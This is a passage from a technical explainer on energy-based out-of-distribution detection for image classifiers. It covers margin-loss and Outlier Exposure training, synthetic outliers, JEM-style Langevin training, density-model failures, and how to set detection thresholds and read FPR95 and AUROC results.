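where q is the highest class probability an ideal classifier would give if x were clean. The score therefore combines two questions, whether x looks like a training outlier and whether it clearly belongs to one class. Suppose there are ten classes and one input has p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, while another has p = 0.6 and q = 1. The margin loss considers the first more normal, with energies of −21.2 and −15.8. Outlier Exposure prefers the second, with confidences of 0.46 and 0.64.

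The theorem describes the best possible outcome with unlimited data, and a real network may do much worse, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared the methods experimentally. Their main experiments took the training outliers from OpenImages, another large collection of photographs, because the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had withdrawn it for containing offensive images. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The averages cover seven sets of test outliers, including two kinds of noise, and one of the seven differs between the two halves of the table.

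| Training outliers | Method | Accuracy | Average FPR95 | FPR95 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Softmax confidence | 95.16% | 53.01% | 60.43% |
| OpenImages | Margin loss | 94.13% | 18.59% | 65.60% |
| OpenImages | Outlier Exposure | 95.06% | 15.20% | 54.05% |
| None | Softmax confidence | 94.84% | 64.62% | 62.91% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | Margin loss | 95.22% | 9.01% | 30.03% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | Outlier Exposure | 95.74% | 8.27% | 26.12% |

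With OpenImages, the margin loss no longer outperformed Outlier Exposure. On CIFAR-100 photographs, the near outliers, it did worse than the plain classifier's softmax confidence. Results were similar with CIFAR-100 as the clean data, where the margin loss also reduced accuracy from 77.16% to 73.47%. Differences in training may explain some of this, since the energy model was fine-tuned for only ten epochs while the other methods followed Outlier Exposure's schedule.

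The choice of outliers probably explains more. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so outliers from that collection resemble CIFAR photographs in everything except content. OpenImages photographs have a different origin, so a binary classifier can tell them from CIFAR-10 partly by appearance rather than content, and it then accepts CIFAR-100 photographs as clean. The low error rates from 2020 are therefore partly due to an unusually good source of outliers. Its creators no longer distribute it, and most applications never had a comparable one.

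Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend multiplying p by the highest class probability when it is not known which outliers the detector will meet. In their test on a network with an extra class for outliers, this lowered the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 photographs from 72.00% with p alone to 55.16%. The same score should also work with the margin loss, because −E = 18p + 5 can be solved for p, but they did not try this.

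The link to binary classification also has a practical benefit. Neither energy term uses class labels, so training can include unlabelled clean inputs. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images had labels, a binary classifier trained alongside the ordinary one had an average FPR95 of 28.43%, compared with 86.41% for Outlier Exposure, which could use only the labelled images.

### An objection to the loss, and an alternative

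Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that the margin loss ignores the partition function, Z. Ignoring Z is harmless for a fixed network, but each fine-tuning step changes the network and therefore Z. So lowering the energy of clean inputs may not raise their probability, because all other energies may fall too. They estimated Z from a collection of images and found that it changed considerably during fine-tuning.

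Their alternative uses only the difference between two energies, from which log Z cancels:

L = −log σ((E(x_out) − E(x_in)) / β)

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), and β sets the scale, with β = 10 in the experiments. If the clean input has an energy of −20 and the outlier −11, the loss is 0.34. If their energies are equal, it is 0.69. The loss approaches zero as the gap grows, and it has no margins to choose or swap.

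The objection is correct about probabilities, but a detector does not need them. It needs a gap, and the margin loss creates one whatever happens to Z. Nor does the new loss recover the density of clean data. For a pair of inputs, it is the usual logistic loss for deciding which one is the outlier, and its ideal solution is

E(x) = −β log(clean density / outlier density) + constant

This produces the same ranking as the ideal solution of the margin loss, and it depends just as much on the outliers used in training. The constant is arbitrary, so the builder has to measure the energies again after fine-tuning before setting a threshold.

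In place of a separate collection of outliers, Wu and colleagues used altered copies of the clean images. They rotated them, cut out patches, shuffled parts of the picture, blurred them, added noise or kept only the edges. Ten epochs of fine-tuning on a ResNet-18 gave these averages over six sets of test outliers:

| Clean data | Energy score, no fine-tuning | Margin loss | Difference loss |
|---|---|---|---|
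| CIFAR-10, FPR95 | 48.24% | 15.61% | 15.33% |
| CIFAR-10, AUROC | 90.00% | 96.22% | 96.30% |
| CIFAR-100, FPR95 | 56.26% | 49.78% | 39.25% |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC | 80.15% | 83.32% | 88.03% |

On CIFAR-10 the two losses perform almost equally well. On CIFAR-100 the difference loss is clearly better, and Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that Z matters. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher and a different weight for the new loss, so we can't tell from this comparison which change helped.

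The altered copies are the more useful finding because they require no data collection. Rotation alone raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 95.83%, almost as high as with all the alterations together, but noise alone lowered it to 88.03%, below the original classifier's. The difference loss also failed on near outliers, raising the FPR95 from 59.21% to 69.94% with CIFAR-100 as the clean data and CIFAR-10 as the test outliers. Wu and colleagues suggest that some altered CIFAR-100 images overlap with CIFAR-10 ones, and they did not see this failure with larger networks.

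Some detectors use no example outliers in training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Heterogeneous Graphs via Energy Propagation* (2025), which looks for abnormal nodes in a network of linked items, keeps only the loss term that pushes clean energies below m_in. That term alone can't guarantee a gap, because a classifier can satisfy it by adding a positive constant to every logit, which lowers the energy of outliers by the same amount.

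### Synthetic outliers

A builder without suitable outliers can also generate them, for example with VOS (virtual outlier synthesis). According to *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026), VOS fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and samples points from the tails, where clean features are rare. It computes the energies of these points and of clean features, and a small function turns each energy into a probability of being clean. Training uses binary cross-entropy loss, with clean inputs labelled 1 and virtual outliers labelled 0. VOS therefore includes the binary classifier from Bitterwolf's theorem by design.

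The benefit of synthetic outliers can be small. In tests by Wu and colleagues, VOS had an average FPR95 of 45.97% on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.24% for the energy score of an ordinary classifier, but its AUROC was slightly lower. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the FPR95 from 56.26% to 54.32%. Points in the tails of a Gaussian are unusual by the network's existing features, so training on them may do little to help it detect outliers whose features look normal. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a key challenge as finding outliers that are diverse and representative but still differ from clean data.

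Newer methods generate whole images with diffusion models, which create pictures by removing noise step by step. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) selects clean features close to the boundary between two classes and pushes them across it. A diffusion model turns the results into images. On CIFAR-100, this method had an average FPR95 of 10.67%, compared with 40.31% for the baseline. *GOOD* (2025) uses an ordinary classifier to steer the diffusion model towards images with a low likelihood and towards sparse regions of the feature space. According to the paper, the outliers can be only as diverse as the diffusion model allows.

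*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to create unfamiliar objects and trains the object detector to assign them to one extra class. If the probability of an extra class serves as the score, the ideal ranking is the same as with the margin loss. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, describes the assumption that outliers are known and labelled in advance as strong but demanding. A builder could also use adversarial examples as the outliers, and the ideal energy would then separate them from clean inputs.

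### Choosing which outliers to show

The example outliers' similarity to the eventual outliers can matter more than their number or variety. Wu and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten Japanese characters and tested it with handwritten digits as outliers. The AUROC was 89.6% without fine-tuning and 91.4% after fine-tuning with CIFAR-10 photographs as example outliers. It reached 99.8% with EMNIST, which contains greyscale handwriting much like the test digits. Altered copies of the clean characters gave 98.6%, a good result when the builder doesn't know what outliers to expect.

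Training outliers that are too easy to recognise can make a detector worse. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used SVHN as the only source of training outliers for CIFAR-10, the binary classifier recognised every new house number. But it accepted all the uniform noise and 77.04% of CIFAR-100 photographs, whereas the softmax confidence of a plain classifier accepted 62.91% of those photographs. Even a good collection of outliers can be spoiled if they are resized with a different method from the clean images, because the network can learn to recognise the resizing and ignore the content. The training results then look perfect, but the detector fails on all other outliers.

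Outlier collections from the web also contain clean images by accident, such as photographs of cats among the supposed outliers for a cat classifier. In terms of the theorem, these images lower p for real cats and so raise the energy of real cats. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the energy score to sort such a collection. After 30 epochs of ordinary training, the method derives two thresholds from the energies of the labelled clean images. For CIFAR-10, an unlabelled image counts as clean if its energy is lower than that of 90% of the labelled images, and as an outlier if its energy is among the highest 30% of the labelled range or above it. The method discards everything in between and trains on the selected outliers as in Outlier Exposure.

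The full method had an average FPR95 of 13.06% on the paper's CIFAR-10 benchmark, compared with 20.49% when all images were sorted into two groups and none were discarded. Plain Outlier Exposure on the unsorted collection had 50.53%, about the same as the energy score of a classifier trained without outliers. The sorting is still rough, since about 30% of unlabelled clean images end up among the outliers if they have the same energies as labelled ones. But a stricter threshold, which started the outlier group at the highest 1% of clean energies, raised the FPR95 to 34.88%, perhaps because too few useful outliers remained.

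Other recent methods change the outliers or their training targets. MixOE, described in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), blends a clean image with an outlier pixel by pixel, so that training also covers the region between them. *AOE* (2026) argues that the uniform target of Outlier Exposure flattens predictions too much and can shrink the gap between clean inputs and outliers. It instead uses the network's own prediction as the target, softened by dividing the logits by a temperature above 1. For an outlier with logits of 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives targets of about 67%, 24% and 9%, instead of 33% for each class.

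Training on outliers can also make a classifier less accurate on known classes when the images look different from its training data. Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way and another with Outlier Exposure. The second was better at detecting most kinds of natural outlier, though not handwritten digits, but its accuracy was over 10% lower on images of the ten known classes that looked different from the training data. They did not test the margin loss, but it also trains the network to react to anything that resembles the outliers, so a builder should check accuracy on blurred, dark or otherwise altered clean images before and after fine-tuning.

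## Training a full energy-based model on clean data alone

A full energy-based model needs only clean data for training, whereas the margin loss also needs outliers collected or generated beforehand. Training draws samples from the model itself and raises their energy, so inputs that wrongly have low energy take the place of the outliers. These inputs change as the model improves. In principle, the resulting energy measures the density of clean data, which neither ordinary classifier training nor the margin loss guarantees.

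### The likelihood gradient

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network's weights to make the training data as probable as possible. By the Gibbs formula, the loss for a clean input x is

−log p(x) = E(x) + log Z

Differentiating Z with respect to the weights turns the second term into an average over the model's own density:

∇ log Z = −(mean of ∇E(x′) over samples x′ from the model)

The gradient of the whole loss is therefore

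mean of ∇E(x) over clean data − mean of ∇E(x′) over samples from the model

A training step moves against this gradient, so it lowers the energy of clean inputs and raises the energy of the samples. This requires drawing the samples but not computing Z.

Without the second half, the network could reduce the loss indefinitely by subtracting ever larger constants from every energy, without changing the density or separating any inputs. With both halves, any constant subtracted from every energy cancels out.

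Suppose there are three possible inputs, a, b and c, all with energy 0, and the training data consist of a and b in equal parts. The model gives each input a probability of 1/3. The gradient for each energy is the input's share of the data minus its probability under the model, so it is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for a and b, and −1/3 for c. Gradient descent therefore lowers the energies of a and b and raises that of c, although c was never labelled as an outlier. The changes shrink as the model's probabilities approach the shares in the data.

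### Langevin sampling

Exact samples are out of reach for images, so training uses Langevin sampling. A chain starts at some image x_0 and repeats the step

x_(t+1) = x_t − (α/2) ∇E(x_t) + noise

Here the gradient is with respect to the pixels, and the noise is Gaussian with variance α. The gradient moves the image towards lower energy, while the noise keeps it from settling in the nearest minimum. If α shrinks slowly and the number of steps grows without limit, the samples follow the model's density.

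Consider one full update of the one-dimensional energy E(x) = (x − m)²/2, where m is the only weight. The density is a bell curve centred on m. Suppose m starts at 0 and the training data consist of the single value 2, so training should move m up to 2.

A chain starts at x = 3 with α = 0.2. The gradient there is 3, so the step leads to 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.7, and noise of +0.1 makes it 2.8. The derivative of the energy with respect to m is m − x, which is −2 at the data point and −2.8 at the sample, a difference of 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, m moves from 0 to −0.08, away from the data.

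The chain was too short. Exact samples would average 0, so the difference would be −2 and m would move to 0.2. The chain's average position after t steps is 3 × 0.9^t, which first falls below 2 at the fourth step, so chains of fewer than four steps move m in the wrong direction on average. After 20 steps the average is 0.36, and the update is close to the exact one.

### The replay buffer and JEM

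Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, trained a network on images this way. Later papers call their model IGEBM. They kept past samples in a replay buffer and started 95% of the chains from those samples and the rest from uniform noise.

Grathwohl and colleagues applied the same method to the energy they had derived from a classifier's logits, and called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. One update goes as follows:

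1. Take a batch of labelled clean images and compute the cross-entropy.
2. Start each chain from a random image in a buffer of 10,000, or, with a probability of 5%, from uniform noise.
3. Run 20 Langevin steps on the logit energy.
4. Add the energy of the clean images minus that of the samples to the cross-entropy, and update the weights.
5. Put the samples into the buffer.

If each sample replaces the one it started from, a chain lasts 20 updates on average, or 400 steps, although each update runs only 20 of those steps.

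The sampler adds less noise than the theory requires. Grathwohl and colleagues used α = 2, for which the noise should have a standard deviation of 1.41. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so that much noise would obscure the image, and they set it to 0.01. If the theory still applied, long chains would sample from a density proportional to exp(−20,000 E(x)) instead of exp(−E(x)). The trained energies would be 20,000 times too small but in the right order, and a detector needs only the order. The more serious problem is that the chains are too short to reach every region.

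JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.8% for the standard version of the same network. Most of that drop in accuracy came from leaving out batch normalisation, a common layer that makes an image's output depend on the rest of its batch during training. The standard version reached 93.6% without it.

### Regions that no chain visits

Each update uses only clean images and the model's own samples. If some outliers lie in a low-energy region that the sampling chains never enter, no update raises their energy, and the detector accepts them. These mistakes matter most for detection and are also the hardest to correct, because the error in the gradient is largest when the sampler fails to reach the model's low-energy regions, as Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) point out in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*.

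Du and Mordatch argue that chains started from uniform noise are equally likely to explore every low-energy region. That is true only if all regions are equally easy to reach from noise, and JEM's samples suggest they are not. On CIFAR-10, new chains almost always produced frogs and old ones almost always produced cars, whereas a properly working sampler would produce every class in the right proportion. The finished model also favoured some classes, and the 100 generated images with the lowest energy were all cars.

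Training is also unstable. Grathwohl and colleagues report that their models regularly diverged. Occasionally the buffer supplied a sample with higher energy than fresh noise, and its gradient was orders of magnitude larger than those of other samples. Clipping the gradients or energies, or ignoring such samples, either failed to help or made the model worse. They were able to continue training by lowering the learning rate, doubling the number of Langevin steps to 40, or restarting from a saved copy with a different random seed.

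As further safeguards, Du and Mordatch limited how sharply the network's output can change with its input and added a small penalty on the squares of all energies. The penalty is needed because the likelihood gradient constrains only the differences between energies, so their values can drift until they cause numerical errors.

Each Langevin step takes about as much computation as one training step of an ordinary classifier, so an update with 20 Langevin steps takes roughly 20 times as much. Without a buffer, Grathwohl and colleagues needed at least 80 steps per update, and training still eventually diverged. With a buffer, one model took about 36 hours to train on a single GPU. Fine-tuning with the margin loss took minutes, but it started from a trained classifier.

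### Training without long chains

*Score matching* fits the slope of the log density, which does not involve Z because Z is the same for every input. In one dimension, the loss is the mean of ½E′(x)² − E″(x) over the data. For E(x) = k(x − m)²/2, where m is the mean of the data and v is their variance, the loss equals ½k²v − k. It is smallest at k = 1/v, which is the correct value, and finding it requires no sampling.

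The loss depends only on the slope of the energy where there are data, which is a weakness for detection. If the clean data form two separate clusters, adding 10 to all energies around one of them leaves the loss unchanged, but clean inputs in that cluster could then have higher energies than outliers. Some versions output only the slope, so they provide no energy to threshold. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore doubt that these versions would be useful for tasks like detection.

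*Noise-contrastive estimation* trains the energy to distinguish clean data from noise whose density q is known. It models the probability that x is clean as σ(−E(x) − log q(x)), where σ is the logistic function. Since the formula already accounts for q, the ideal energy gives the density of clean data itself. But the noise has to resemble the data, and such noise is hard to find for images. If the noise is too different, the task is too easy for the network to learn anything from it, as happened in Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiment with uniform noise.

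*A learned sampler* replaces the chains with a second network that generates samples directly. VERA trains this network to produce varied, low-energy images. Training still doesn't correct the energy in regions that the generator misses.

*Recovery likelihood* adds noise to a clean image and trains the model to sample the original given the noisy copy. The energy of a candidate x includes a term for its squared distance from the noisy copy, which keeps the sampling chain near that copy, so a short chain is enough. But with little noise, the samples also stay near the training data, so training does little to raise the energy of distant outliers.

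*On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) compared short Langevin chains, score matching and VERA, using the same small network for all three on each image dataset. It included a normalizing flow for reference, which is a density model built from invertible steps so that its density can be computed exactly. The paper reports the area under the precision-recall curve. With equal numbers of clean inputs and outliers, guessing scores 50% and a completely reversed ranking scores about 31%.

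With CIFAR-10 as the clean data and SVHN as the outliers, the Langevin model scored 60.72%, with a spread of ±24.59 points. Score matching reached 45.75%, VERA 37.27% and the flow 31.58%, which almost completely reverses the earlier ranking. Across all datasets, including tables of sensor readings, the Langevin model did 11.9% better than the flow in relative terms, VERA 4.3% better and score matching 4.3% worse. Elflein and colleagues conclude that energy-based models have no consistent advantage. Because results vary so much between runs, anyone who wants to use one of these models should train several.

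### What the 2019 models detected

Grathwohl and colleagues tested JEM, IGEBM and a flow called Glow, all trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and each constant image has the same value in every pixel.

| Score | Model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Constant images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log density | Glow | 5% | 55% | 57% | 0% |
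| Log density | IGEBM | 63% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| Log density | JEM | 67% | 67% | 75% | 51% |
| Softmax confidence | Plain classifier | 93% | 85% | 62% | 99% |
| Softmax confidence | JEM | 89% | 87% | 79% | 84% |
| Gradient norm | Glow | 95% | 46% | 29% | not available |
| Gradient norm | IGEBM | 84% | 55% | 66% | 0% |
| Gradient norm | JEM | 83% | 82% | 79% | 75% |

JEM and IGEBM did much better than Glow on house numbers, but a plain classifier's softmax confidence did even better, at 93%, and required no sampling. JEM's own softmax confidence also did better than its density on all four sets. The extra training helped with the faces, where JEM's density reached 75%, compared with 62% for the plain classifier.

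Glow's 5% means it separated the two datasets almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. Du and Mordatch measured 24% for Glow on the same pair, so the figure depends on the particular model, though both results are far worse than guessing.

### Why a density model can prefer outliers

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues had documented this reversal the year before in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). Their Glow model, trained on CIFAR-10, needed 3.46 bits per pixel value to encode new CIFAR-10 images, 2.39 for SVHN images of house numbers and 0.59 for constant images. Fewer bits mean a higher density. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN adds up to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had about 2^3300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

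PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, two other kinds of density model, had the same problem. Averaging five Glow models did not remove it, and stopping the training early would not have removed it either. The effect goes in one direction only. A Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to SVHN.

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The average pixel values are similar, but SVHN's variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. Their derivation is approximate and covers only a restricted version of Glow, but it implies that moving all pixels closer to mid-grey should raise the density. When they tested this, the density rose for both datasets.

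Even a perfect model can behave like this. If clean data have 3,072 independent coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the exact energy is half the squared distance from the centre. Clean inputs then have energies of about 1,536, with a standard deviation of 39. Outliers with the same mean but 20% less variance have energies of about 1,229, almost eight standard deviations lower. A detector that flags only high energies would accept practically all of these outliers, even though the model's density is exactly right.

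### The typical set

In the same example, the centre has an energy of 0 and therefore the highest density, but samples almost never fall near it because there is so little space around it compared with further out. Almost all samples lie in a thin shell at a distance of about √3072, or 55, from the centre. This shell is the typical set, the region that contains nearly all the probability.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed a test of whether a batch of inputs belongs to this set. The test compares the batch's average negative log density with the average over the training data and flags a large difference in either direction. Log Z cancels, so energies would work in place of negative log densities. To set the threshold, they drew many batches of the same size from held-out clean data and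 chose a value that the difference stayed below for 99% of them.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two and all SVHN batches of ten, while flagging about 1% of clean batches. Larger batches help because their averages vary less. A detector that must judge each input separately can't average over a batch, and the real distributions of log density overlap much more than those in the bell-curve example.

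The test also fails when outliers and clean data have the same average density. It flagged only about 20% of batches of CIFAR-100 photographs, even when each batch had 150 images. With a Glow model trained on CelebA, the densities of faces and CIFAR images overlapped so closely that the test could not separate them at any batch size.

To score single inputs, Grathwohl and colleagues tried the length of the gradient of the log density with respect to the pixels. They reasoned that density must fall off steeply around a point that has high density but lies outside the typical set, so a long gradient counts as abnormal. This score raised JEM's AUROC from 67% to 83% on SVHN and from 67% to 82% on CIFAR-100, but the plain classifier's softmax confidence still had a higher AUROC on both.

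But this argument fails for the bell curve, where the gradient's length equals the distance from the centre. That distance is about 55 for clean inputs, 50 for the low-variance outliers and zero for an outlier at the centre, so the score would rate both kinds of outlier as more normal than clean data. IGEBM's gradient score failed similarly, with an AUROC of 0% on constant images. The improvement in JEM is real, but a builder can't count on it in another model.

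*Revisiting Energy-based Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) concludes that an energy score is one informative view of the data but not a complete solution.

### Density of features instead of pixels

The typical set explains how the ranking can be reversed, but a model could also fail because it has learned the wrong properties of the images. Nalisnick and colleagues suspected in 2018 that density models capture low-level statistics, such as smoothness, better than content. Elflein and colleagues tested this by training energy-based models on the features of a trained classifier instead of on pixels. Detection of natural outliers showed an average relative improvement of 53.65%, and all three training methods benefited.

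Adding a cross-entropy term to the training, as in JEM, improved the detection of natural outliers by 29.61% on average, but with CIFAR-10 and Langevin sampling it made detection worse by 10.82%. A large weight on the cross-entropy also caused the density to grow exponentially with distance from the training data, which made noise and other strange inputs harder to detect.

*Energy Correction Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) also trains an energy-based model on the features that a trained classifier extracts from clean images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the model matched or improved on strong detectors that measure distances between features. This is probably the more sensible version of the method for someone who already has a classifier, since features are much easier to model than pixels. But it can't recover differences that the classifier has discarded,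 such as those between dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' experiment.

### Models from 2026

Lee and colleagues applied the 2019 training method to ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels. Their energy function is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Its input is a compressed version of each image from a separately trained autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Training uses 40 Langevin steps per update, with a buffer of 16,000 samples and 1% restarts. One term in the loss trains the sampler to produce varied, low-energy samples, and another aligns the transformer's features for clean images with those of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model.

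The paper reports that each image in an update requires the equivalent of about 95 passes through the network, compared with three for a diffusion model. But 50,000 updates were enough to train the model, and total computation was less than a quarter of what a comparable diffusion model needed. The largest model took about six days to train on four H200 GPUs.

The table gives the AUROC with ImageNet as the clean data. For the diffusion model, the score is its error in removing noise added to the image.

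| Outliers | Transformer energy model | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 90.4% | 77.7% |
| Textures | 68.7% | 43.9% |
| SUN (scenes) | 64.0% | 50.5% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.6% | 66.9% |
| Average | 71.7% | 59.8% |

The energy takes a single pass through the network to compute and beats the diffusion score on three of the four sets, but it is still a poor detector of scenes and textures. Lee and colleagues did not compare it with scores from an ordinary classifier, so we can't tell whether detection alone justifies the training.

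The model does not learn from clean data alone, since the autoencoder and DINOv2 were each trained on their own data. To find out whether DINOv2 explains the advantage, Lee and colleagues tested another diffusion-type model with and without the same kind of alignment. That model averaged 54.9% with alignment and 57.3% without it. This rules out a general benefit from alignment, but alignment could still help the energy specifically. Testing their own model without DINOv2 would have settled the question.

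Other recent methods train energies without the model's own samples, but Lee and colleagues' survey suggests that many would be awkward to use as detectors. One kind learns a separate energy for each noise level of a diffusion process, so it doesn't provide a single score. Equilibrium Matching (2025) learns the energy's slope directly, and its variants with an explicit energy generate much worse images. Energy Matching (2025) has an explicit energy but combines the sampling approach with another objective, and its image generation experiments use images of at most 32 by 32 pixels.

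*Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (Zemouri, 2026) uses an autoencoder to improve the samples. Each image goes through ten Langevin steps, then the autoencoder, which moves it closer to realistic images, and then ten more Langevin steps. The autoencoder trains first on real images and then on the samples in the buffer, with an extra term that rewards low-energy reconstructions.

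Zemouri reports AUROCs between 96.80% and 98.35% and an FPR95 as low as 1.21%, but these figures are much weaker evidence than they look. The only clean data are MNIST, small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the paper does not name the outliers. The scores are also the best that each run reached during training. Choosing that point requires labelled outliers of the kind the detector will encounter, which someone training on clean data alone does not have.

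In each run, Zemouri saved the model with the largest gap between the energies of clean images and buffer samples, a criterion that needs no outliers. Several of these models generated only a few kinds of digit, so a wide gap can mean that the sampler has collapsed onto a small region. He also sees a link between very low buffer energies and good detection, but his figures hardly support one. Among the nine runs he lists, the one with the lowest buffer energy had the second-worst AUROC.

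## Setting the threshold and judging reliability on natural outliers

An energy needs a threshold before it can serve as a detector. Clean data are enough to set the threshold, but only a test on outliers shows how many the detector will catch. The result depends on the outliers, the clean data and the type of network.

### Choosing the threshold

The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside clean inputs that the network did not see in training, from the same source as the inputs the system will receive.
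2. Compute their energies.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean inputs that the system may reject.
4. Place the threshold so that this share of the energies lies above it.
5. Test the detector on outliers that served neither for training nor for tuning.

With 2,000 held-out inputs and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 1,900th energy in ascending order, which leaves 100 above it. *TriScore* applies the same rule to its own score, and Liu and colleagues also set the threshold from clean data. Training tends to lower the energies of training inputs more than those of new clean inputs, so a threshold set on training inputs would usually be too low, and the detector would reject more clean inputs than planned. With a single threshold, the detector accepts every input whose energy is below it, including inputs that some attacks have given unusually low energies.

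The true false-alarm rate will differ a little from the chosen one because the held-out inputs are a sample. For a chosen rate a and n inputs, the standard error is about √(a(1 − a)/n). With a rate of 5% and 2,000 inputs, that is about half a percentage point. Lower rates need far more data, since at a rate of 0.01%, even 100,000 clean inputs leave only ten above the threshold, and the standard error is about a third of the rate.

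The plain energy score has nothing to tune, but choosing the margins, the training outliers or one of several scores by their results on outliers counts as tuning. Several earlier papers tuned and tested on the same outliers, which makes a method look better than it is. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) use different outliers for tuning and testing. With ImageNet as the clean data, they tune on 5,000 clean photographs and 1,763 outliers, then test on 45,000 other clean photographs and five sets of outliers. The tuning and test outliers share no categories. For the CIFAR tests, they also removed 1,203 pictures from one outlier set because these overlapped with the clean data.

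### Why the false-alarm rate matters so much

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are outliers, and rejects 5% of clean inputs. A detector with an FPR95 of 33% catches 67 of the outliers and raises about 50,000 false alarms. A detector with an FPR95 of 3.3% catches 97 but raises just as many false alarms, because both thresholds reject 5% of clean inputs. At one minute per alarm, a person would need more than 800 hours to check all the alarms from either detector. Liu and colleagues measured roughly these two FPR95 values on CIFAR-10, before and after fine-tuning.

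With a higher threshold, the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more outliers. The number of extra misses depends on how much the energies of clean inputs and outliers overlap, and FPR95 measures this overlap at only one threshold. The last two rows of the table are based on the assumption that both groups of energies follow bell curves of equal width.

| Clean inputs rejected | FPR95 of the detector | Outliers caught | False alarms | Real alarms |
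|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 67 | 49,995 | 1 in 747 |
| 5% | 3.3% | 97 | 49,995 | 1 in 516 |
| 0.1% | 33% | 16 | 1,000 | 1 in 64 |
| 0.1% | 3.3% | 65 | 1,000 | 1 in 16 |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% raises the value of an alarm far more than a tenfold improvement in FPR95 does. The better detector still helps at the stricter threshold, where it catches four times as many outliers for the same amount of checking. Real energies don't follow bell curves exactly, so the builder has to measure the share of outliers caught at the false-alarm rate the system will use. The test set also needs enough outliers for a precise measurement, since with 100, a measured rate of 67% has a standard error of almost five percentage points.

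A false-alarm rate of 5% can be acceptable if a false alarm does little harm, for example when it only sends the input to a slower but more reliable model. Because outliers are so rare here, the share of all inputs that raise an alarm almost equals the false-alarm rate, so the builder can monitor that rate without labels. If the share rises from 5% to 8%, either the clean inputs have changed or outliers have become much more common.

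### The same score on different outliers

Liu and colleagues report averages, but the results differ widely between sets of outliers. The table gives the FPR95 of three scores without fine-tuning. The Textures set contains close-ups of surfaces and patterns, while Places365, LSUN and iSUN contain scenes.

| Outliers | CIFAR-10: softmax | CIFAR-10: energy | CIFAR-10: Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100: softmax | CIFAR-100: energy | CIFAR-100: Mahalanobis |
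|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28% | 52.79% | 15.00% | 83.29% | 79.41% | 39.39% |
| SVHN | 48.49% | 35.59% | 12.89% | 84.59% | 85.82% | 57.52% |
| Places365 | 59.48% | 40.14% | 68.57% | 82.84% | 80.56% | 88.83% |
| LSUN-Crop | 30.80% | 8.26% | 39.22% | 66.54% | 35.32% | 91.18% |
| LSUN-Resize | 52.15% | 27.58% | 42.62% | 82.42% | 79.47% | 21.23% |
| iSUN | 56.03% | 33.68% | 44.18% | 82.80% | 81.04% | 26.10% |

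The energy score worked best on LSUN-Crop with either kind of clean data. With CIFAR-100, it accepted at least 79% of the outliers in each of the other five sets, while an uninformative score would accept 95%. It did worst on house numbers, accepting 85.82% of them, slightly more than softmax confidence did.

A builder who compares detectors on only FPR95 or only AUROC can miss part of how they differ. With CIFAR-10 as the clean data and textures as the outliers, energy had a lower FPR95 than softmax confidence but also a lower AUROC (85.22% compared with 88.50%). Energy therefore rejected more textures at the threshold, but the textures it accepted must have ranked deeper among the clean images than those softmax confidence accepted.

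How hard a set of outliers is to detect depends on the clean data. When Liu and colleagues used house numbers as the clean data, the energy score accepted 9.13% of CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 35.59% of house numbers when the two datasets swapped roles. LSUN-Crop, the easiest set for the CIFAR classifiers, was the hardest for the house-number classifier, with an FPR95 of 26.02%.

### Mahalanobis distance

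Mahalanobis distance did far better than energy on textures and house numbers, and far worse on Places365 and LSUN-Crop. It uses the features instead of the logits:

d²(x) = min over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

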